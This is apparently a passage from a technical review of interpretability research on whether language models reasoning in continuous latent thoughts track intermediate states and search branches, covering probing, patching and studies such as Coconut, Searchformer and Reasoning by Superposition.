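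The model could also get a correct answer without computing the early states anywhere, by merging the updates first. For the inputs 6, 9 and 7, multiplying by 9 and adding 1, then multiplying by 7 and adding 1, is the same as

s → 63s + 8, or 13s + 8 (mod 50)

Applied to 6, this gives 86, which leaves the correct answer, 36. The usual intermediate state, 5, never appears.

A network can merge many pairs of updates at once, as in the five-equation problem. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) shows how a network could compute parity this way, without a running state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes the same approach for rearrangements and derives a way to recognise it. If each layer doubles the number of steps combined, the number of states a probe can read should also double with each layer. For Liang and Pan's model, a more direct test would be to probe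 for the merged update's 13 and 8 instead of the missing 5.

Researchers call this kind of method a shortcut, which can be misleading. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses the word for any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of steps, even if it is correct for every input. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) says that Liang and Pan found shortcut-like pathways in longer problems. Their model's method is sound if it merges the updates and so skips the usual states, but unreliable if it looks only at the last few inputs, because earlier inputs may matter.

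For the longest problems modulo 50, the low accuracy suggests that the model uses an unreliable method. The explanation is less clear for problems with around five hops. The early states are relevant too often to be unnecessary, and they reappear when the lookup-table task gets easier, so the logit lens can read them when the model forms them in the thoughts. It is therefore more likely that the model doesn't compute them separately than that it stores them in a form the lens can't read, but it could still be merging updates or computing the states at earlier positions. With a prime modulus, the early states are missing because the model never learned to solve the problems.

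Results from a three-layer network trained from scratch on one artificial task can't show which of these explanations applies to larger pretrained models. Testing versions with up to seven layers doesn't help much, because a pretrained model has also already learned arithmetic and ways to look up information, which this network had to learn from a few thousand examples.

Compressibility also doesn't easily explain why steps disappear in word problems. When the model works with ordinary numbers, adding 5 to a total or multiplying it by 3 never makes two different totals equal, so these updates preserve everything by Liang and Pan's definition. Yet Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search found far fewer complete solutions in the thoughts as word problems got longer.

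Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a similar decline on GSM8K in every GPT-2 model they trained. Beyond the first steps, the thought at a given position rarely matched the written step at the same position. A control that replaced continuous thoughts with learned tokens that are the same for every question showed the same decline, so the loss of later matches doesn't depend on feeding hidden vectors back into the model. Overall, the control's hidden states still matched written intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

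In the same study, removing the thoughts cut CODI's accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6%, so the model did use them in some way. When Aswal and colleagues patched single thoughts into a run on a different question, they recovered only a little of the original output, but patching all the thoughts together recovered much more. In longer word problems, a step might be spread over several thoughts, so that no single thought shows it clearly. Liang and Pan patched one position at a time, so their experiments could have missed early steps stored this way.

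## Do explored states and dead ends remain decodable after training on search?

The evidence is indirect because the models trained on full searches are not the ones that researchers have examined for hidden search. Searchformer and Stream of Search learned from written searches, including the dead ends, but they still write out a search before they answer. Researchers have looked for hidden search on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about category membership, in models that learned from traces containing only the correct path. Some small networks trained from scratch on these puzzles follow several branches at once in their continuous thoughts. Fine-tuned language models usually have the answer before their first continuous thought, and it is unclear how they get it.

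### What a search would leave behind

In an arithmetic problem, every intermediate result contributes to the answer, but a search also visits states that turn out to be useless. Finding the useful states in a network's activations doesn't show that the network searched, because any method of finding the right path has to represent that path.

Take the task of getting from S to G in this graph, where each arrow works in one direction only:

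```
S → A → C
S → B → G
S → D → E
```

Suppose a depth-first search starts at S and tries the branches in alphabetical order. It goes to A and C, reaches a dead end, backs up to S, then goes to B and reaches G. The solution path is S, B, G. The search stops at G, so it never visits the branch with D and E, which is also a dead end. C and E are therefore a matched pair. Both are two steps from S and neither leads to G, so they differ only in that the search visits C and not E.

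Other methods also find the route, and each would leave something different in the activations:

| Method | What a probe could find |
|---|---|
| Depth-first search | A and C as visited, D and E as unvisited |
| Breadth-first search, one level at a time | A, B and D after one step, then C, G and E |
| Search backwards from G | B, then S |
| Distance heuristic | B as one step from G, and A, C, D and E as unable to reach it |
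| Memorised path | S, B and G |

Only the depth-first search explores just one of C and E. A breadth-first search explores both, so the comparison would need a node that is too far away or that S can't reach. A backward search visits no dead ends in this graph, so the network could have searched backward even if a probe found no trace of A and C.

The question also names every node, so the network will have vectors for C and E whether or not it visits them. The probe therefore has to decode whether the network visited C. Even then, the probe might compute this itself, because the question determines which nodes a depth-first search visits. Here, a probe that could decode the answer, B, would only have to determine that A comes before B in the alphabet and D comes after it.

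### What written searches contain

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers from scratch to imitate A\*, a search algorithm that always expands the node with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated distance to the goal. The tasks were mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto docks. The transformers learned to write a trace of the search, followed by the final plan. The trace has a "create" line whenever A\* adds a node to the frontier (the nodes found but not yet expanded) and a "close" line whenever it expands one. Each line gives the node's position, its cost from the start and its estimated distance to the goal.

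One of their examples is a small maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0):

| Square | Cost so far | Estimated distance left | Lines in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | 3 | create, close |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | create, close |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | create, close |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | create |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | create, close |

The square (1, 1) lies on an equally short route, but the search reaches the goal through (0, 0) first and never expands (1, 1). A probe could therefore try to distinguish states that were expanded, states still waiting on the frontier, and states that were never found. The trace also contains the distances that a heuristic would use. A network that internalised such traces might keep these distances but lose the record of which states the search visited.

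For more than 90% of the test mazes, the models wrote traces and plans thousands of tokens long without an error. To get shorter traces, Lehnert and colleagues sampled many solutions per task, kept those that reached an optimal plan with a shorter trace than the original, and trained the model further on them. The resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles with 26.8% fewer search steps on average than their version of A\*. It may have learned a better heuristic, or it may now check some states without writing them down. Probing the model before and after the extra training could help distinguish these explanations, but Searchformer still writes out most of its search.

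Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a game of combining numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A game with four numbers has 24 possible first moves (six pairs times four operations). The researchers generated 500,000 traces with 12 variants of depth-first and breadth-first search. The traces explicitly state the current state, the goal, the order of exploration, each backtracking move and each check against the goal. They leave out the heuristic, the estimated value of each state and the reasons for discarding branches. The researchers expected the model to develop its own internal versions of what the traces left out.

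Only about 57% of these traces reach a solution, yet a model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the same kind of model trained on optimal solutions. Some of this gain probably comes from writing down several attempts, which a model that had internalised the search couldn't do.

The traces would also be hard to use in a study of hidden search. Removing the trace from a failed search would leave no answer to train on. The trained model also didn't follow any one strategy. Gandhi and colleagues measured overlap as the number of states two searches share divided by the number in the longer search, and the model's highest average overlap with any of the original strategies was 0.57. Without a fixed strategy, researchers can't say which states the model should have visited once it stops writing them down.

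### The case that Coconut searches in parallel

ProsQA turns a graph into sentences. "Every dax is a wug" represents an arrow from dax to wug, and the question asks which of two categories someone belongs to. When trained to write out its reasoning, GPT-2 often invented arrows or followed a path to the wrong category, and it scored 77.5%, compared with 97.0% for Coconut.

Hao and colleagues stopped Coconut after one or two continuous thoughts and made it write the rest of the path. They took the probability of the first category it wrote as the model's estimate of how promising that node was. In their example, Alex belongs directly to four categories, including "lempus" and "grimpus". After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, 0.33. After two, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus" but not from "lempus". Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first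 search, because the model didn't commit to the branch that ranked highest after the first thought.

Across the test set, the model spread its probability more widely after the first thought than after the second. Its estimates were also more accurate for nodes near the end of a branch than for nodes with many steps remaining. Hao and colleagues therefore argue that thoughts help by delaying the choice until it is easier.

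A spread of probabilities can also come from uncertainty alone. A model that hadn't searched beyond Alex's four categories would still have to divide its probability among them. The later preference for "rorpus" shows that the model could end up on another branch, but it doesn't show that the model had explored both branches.

Coconut's accuracy rose as Hao and colleagues increased the number of thoughts before it started writing. But with fewer thoughts, the model had to write more steps, so this experiment compares thoughts with written steps, not with an immediate answer.

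Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how such a search could work in a transformer with two layers. In their construction, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all nodes v in V_c

V_c is the set of nodes that the search can reach within c steps, and u_v is the vector for node v. All these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the sum keeps the nodes separate. Each new thought takes four operations:

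1. The first layer copies the start and end of each arrow to the token that marks the end of that arrow.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow whose start is already in the sum.
3. It adds the nodes at the ends of those arrows.
4. A feed-forward step removes noise and gives all remaining nodes equal weight.

At the end, the network picks whichever candidate answer has more weight in the thought.

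In the small graph, the first thought is (u_S + u_A + u_B + u_D)/2. The second contains all seven nodes, each with a weight of 1/√7, or about 0.38. If the candidates are G and some node that S can't reach, G scores 0.38 and the other node scores 0, so the model chooses G. The dead ends C and E have the same weight as G and stay in every later thought, with nothing to mark them as failures. A linear probe could read them easily.

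Zhu and colleagues call such a sum a superposition. With superposition, the number of thoughts only has to match the longest distance between two nodes in the graph. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes, although no one had proved that fewer steps would be insufficient.

They then trained a two-layer network from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, in which every node has its own token and solutions take three or four steps. It solved nearly all the problems. The same network solved only about 75% when it wrote out its reasoning or answered directly, and a 12-layer network with written reasoning reached 83%. To see which branches the two-layer network followed, Zhu and colleagues measured how much attention its thoughts paid to each arrow, summed over the attention heads:

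| Where the arrow starts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A node not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Any reachable node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| A node on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| A frontier node on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The network clearly distinguishes reachable nodes from unreachable ones, and it attends to wrong branches as well as the right one, but older dead ends seem to become weaker. At step 4, the average of 0.29 for reachable nodes includes the frontier, so nodes the search has already passed must average less than that, which isn't far above the 0.12 for nodes it hasn't reached. Similarly, the thought vectors are closest to nodes on the correct path, then to other frontier nodes. The trained network therefore resembles the construction in how it expands the search, but it doesn't give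 every explored state equal weight.

Training may encourage the network to represent wrong branches as well as the correct one. After i thoughts, the network is trained to predict the i-th node on the correct path. If it can't yet identify the correct branch, it does best by spreading probability over all nodes i steps away. It still has to follow the wrong branches to find those nodes, so their presence in its thoughts is good evidence of search. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the correct node with a random frontier node as the training target, the network did equally well and its thoughts looked similar. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) examines how training produces these thoughts in the same kind of graph problem.

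### Fine-tuned models hardly need their thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the thoughts short on the puzzles, as they had on arithmetic. On ProsQA and the similar ProntoQA, Coconut and CODI models rarely needed any thoughts to reach their usual answer, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps.

Coconut's higher accuracy could also come from its training on reasoning traces. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA with Coconut and 76.0% when trained on answers alone, without traces. In their models trained to answer directly, with a trace or with thoughts, this 22-point gap shrank to at most 0.4 points.

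Training a network in all three modes could itself teach it to answer without thoughts, as may have happened with arithmetic. That training doesn't explain the early-stopping results on ProsQA, which came from models trained only to answer after thoughts.

Hao and colleagues' own comparisons on ProsQA support the same conclusion. A model trained on Coconut's schedule, with identical pause tokens in place of the continuous thoughts, scored 96.6%. The highest score, 98.2%, came from a model that internalised its reasoning as the trace was removed in stages and that uses no continuous thoughts.

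Dilgren and Wiegreffe also offer a different interpretation of the probabilities that Hao and colleagues saw as evidence of search. They found that the node with the highest probability was already the model's final answer. Under this interpretation, the rise in its probability from the first thought to the second would reflect growing confidence in that answer rather than a narrowing search.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, applied the output layer to the thoughts at every step and compared these probabilities for the correct next node, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and all other nodes. In a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next node had the highest probability until the last step, when the final answer did. In GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut, the final answer had the highest probability from the start.

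They also removed the thoughts entirely. These are the accuracies (in %) on ProsQA for the fine-tuned models, and on the simplified version for the networks trained from scratch:

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100 | 100 |
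| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2 | 16.0 |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2 | 34.1 |

The networks trained from scratch do depend on their thoughts. In the two-layer version, the correct next node received the most probability, but its wrong neighbours still received a substantial share, which agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found. However, the wrong neighbours are only alternatives to the next correct step. If a network followed a wrong branch further, most nodes along it would count as "other". Zhu and colleagues' measure gives better evidence of search because their frontier includes nodes several steps along a wrong branch.

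The drop to 13.8% probably overstates how much of the answer comes from the thoughts. Choosing between the two candidates at random would give 50%, so without thoughts the network must often output some other node. It had learned to output the first node on the path after one thought and the second after two, so removing the thoughts may make it give the wrong kind of answer.

### Why might fine-tuning and training from scratch differ?

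Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that pretraining teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers. When they gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several token vectors, its predictions became much more concentrated near the output, while those of a copy with random weights stayed spread out. A continuous thought is a final-layer vector, so any such narrowing in the last layers affects it directly.

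They also found little sign of superposition in models without special training. They tested these models with Soft Thinking, which replaces each written token with a probability-weighted average of token vectors. In QwQ-32B, using only the most likely token instead of the average hardly changed the hidden states, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. But the most likely token usually dominated the average anyway, so this change removed little information. The mean entropy was 0.18 nats, roughly equivalent to a choice among 1.2 equally likely tokens.

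The two sets of ProsQA models differ in more than pretraining. The networks trained from scratch had a simpler dataset and one token per node. Their training schedule had them predict a single node after each number of thoughts, whereas the fine-tuned models learned to write the whole remaining path. Training a randomly initialised GPT-2 on the original puzzles with the original schedule would isolate the effect of pretraining. A network trained from scratch on full traces and then on thoughts still gave some probability to wrong neighbours, so written traces alone don't seem to prevent superposition.

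Width also matters. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues varied width and depth while keeping the number of parameters at about 15 million. A two-layer network with vectors of 768 entries averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. A 12-layer network with vectors of 320 entries averaged 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without, so the thoughts hardly helped. The method may have been harder to learn in the narrow networks. A vector needs enough entries to keep the nodes summed in it distinct, but 320 should be enough for the simplified task, which has only 40 tokens.

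All these results come from applying the output layer to hidden states, which can miss information stored in another format. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition as a distribution over tokens, so this method fits their definition. A fine-tuned model's hidden states could still encode rejected branches in directions that don't affect the output layer's predictions. A trained probe might detect those branches, but it would need the usual controls.

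### Could the search happen while the model reads the question?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their models may search as they process the question. Their experiments show that the thoughts are unnecessary, but not what the models compute before them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call the fine-tuned model's method a shortcut because the model gets the answer in one forward pass and then copies it through the thoughts. But a sound search could take place across the many layers of one forward pass. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say their results don't cover models that have internalised their steps.

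Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a search of this kind in a six-layer network they trained from scratch on 16-node trees. Each prompt lists a tree's edges in random order, then the goal and the root, and the network writes the path from root to goal. It was correct on 99.7% of new trees. Its training data contained correct paths but no searches, so the network is neither an internalised model nor one prompted to answer directly. Although it writes out the whole path, it has to work out which branch contains the goal before it can choose the first node.

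The network works backwards from the goal. The first layer copies the start of each arrow to the position of its end, where a linear probe could then identify the whole arrow almost perfectly (an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before the first layer). At the position where the network writes its next node, later layers begin with the goal, find the arrow that leads to it and copy in the node at the arrow's start. Each layer goes one step further up the tree, so five layers can cover five steps.

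To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of an attention head with its output on a different tree. The two trees shared only the node that the head was supposed to find, such as the one two steps above the goal. If the head contributes nothing else, the swap shouldn't matter. They measured the share of the network's performance that survived:

recovered = (L_swapped − L_random) / (L_normal − L_random)

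L is the prediction error, measured after the swap, with uniform guessing, or in the normal network. The network kept nearly all its performance for paths of up to five steps, which is causal evidence for the account.

In the small graph, this method would go from G to B to S without visiting A, C, D or E. In a tree, only one arrow leads to each node, so a backward search has only one path to follow. A network that searches this way can therefore find the correct path without visiting any dead ends that a probe could decode.

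For longer paths, the network also works backwards from other nodes, at other token positions, and joins the pieces at the end. It computes these pieces before determining which ones belong to the solution, so some may be off the solution path. A probe that decoded those pieces would reveal off-path states, but not branches that the network had explored and abandoned. When neither method is enough, the network uses a heuristic that checks whether the current node's children are leaves, the ends of branches.

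ProsQA solutions take three to six steps, and GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so a search like this would fit within its layers. It would be harder than in a tree because several arrows can lead to the same category and the model has two possible answers to work back from. Zhu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no fixed number of layers can solve such problems on graphs of every size, but we can infer little from that about paths this short. It is still unknown whether GPT-2 searches while it reads ProsQA. Answer-only training gets about 76%, well above the 50% for guessing, so the puzzles probably contain some cues that don't require a full search.

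### An experiment on dead ends

A direct test would start with small graphs like the one above and a single depth-first strategy that tries branches in the order the question lists them. The answer would be only the first node after S on the route found, so that it doesn't spell out the path. One network would learn to write the full search, including dead ends and backtracking, before its trace was removed in stages. A second would learn from the same questions and answers, but with traces that contain only the solution path. Both would end up answering without writing a trace first.

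The traces have to be short, because removing a 2,000-token trace like Searchformer's would take 250 epochs at the usual eight tokens per epoch. A long search is also unlikely to survive in its original form, since a fixed number of layers allows only a few states to be visited in sequence.

The next step would be to train probes at every layer and position to distinguish explored dead ends, such as C, from matched unvisited nodes, such as E. Each pair should have the same distance from the start and the same number of arrows, and node names should be random. The probe also has to work before the answer becomes decodable, because a depth-first search stops when it finds the goal, so the visited branches can be inferred from the answer and the branch order. The second network has that information too. If visits are easier to decode in the first network, the search traces are probably the reason.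 If they are equally easy to decode in both, either the second network learned to search without such traces or the probe is computing the visits itself.

Patching can then test whether the network uses the rejection of a branch. Suppose a question lists the branches in the order A, B, D, and both A and B lead to G. The search tries A first, so the answer is A. The donor question lists them as A, D, B. There, A is a dead end and D leads to G, so the answer is D. The researcher copies only the activation from which the probe reads that A has failed:

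| What the activation carries | Expected answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| A is a dead end | B |
| The donor's finished answer | D |
| Nothing the network uses | A |

If the answer changes to B across many questions, the network uses the rejection of A to choose its route. A network that checks all branches at once and takes the first one that works would also answer B. To distinguish this parallel search from a depth-first search, the researcher could probe for whether D leads to G in the original question. A parallel search would have computed this, but a depth-first search stops before it reaches D and doesn't need to.
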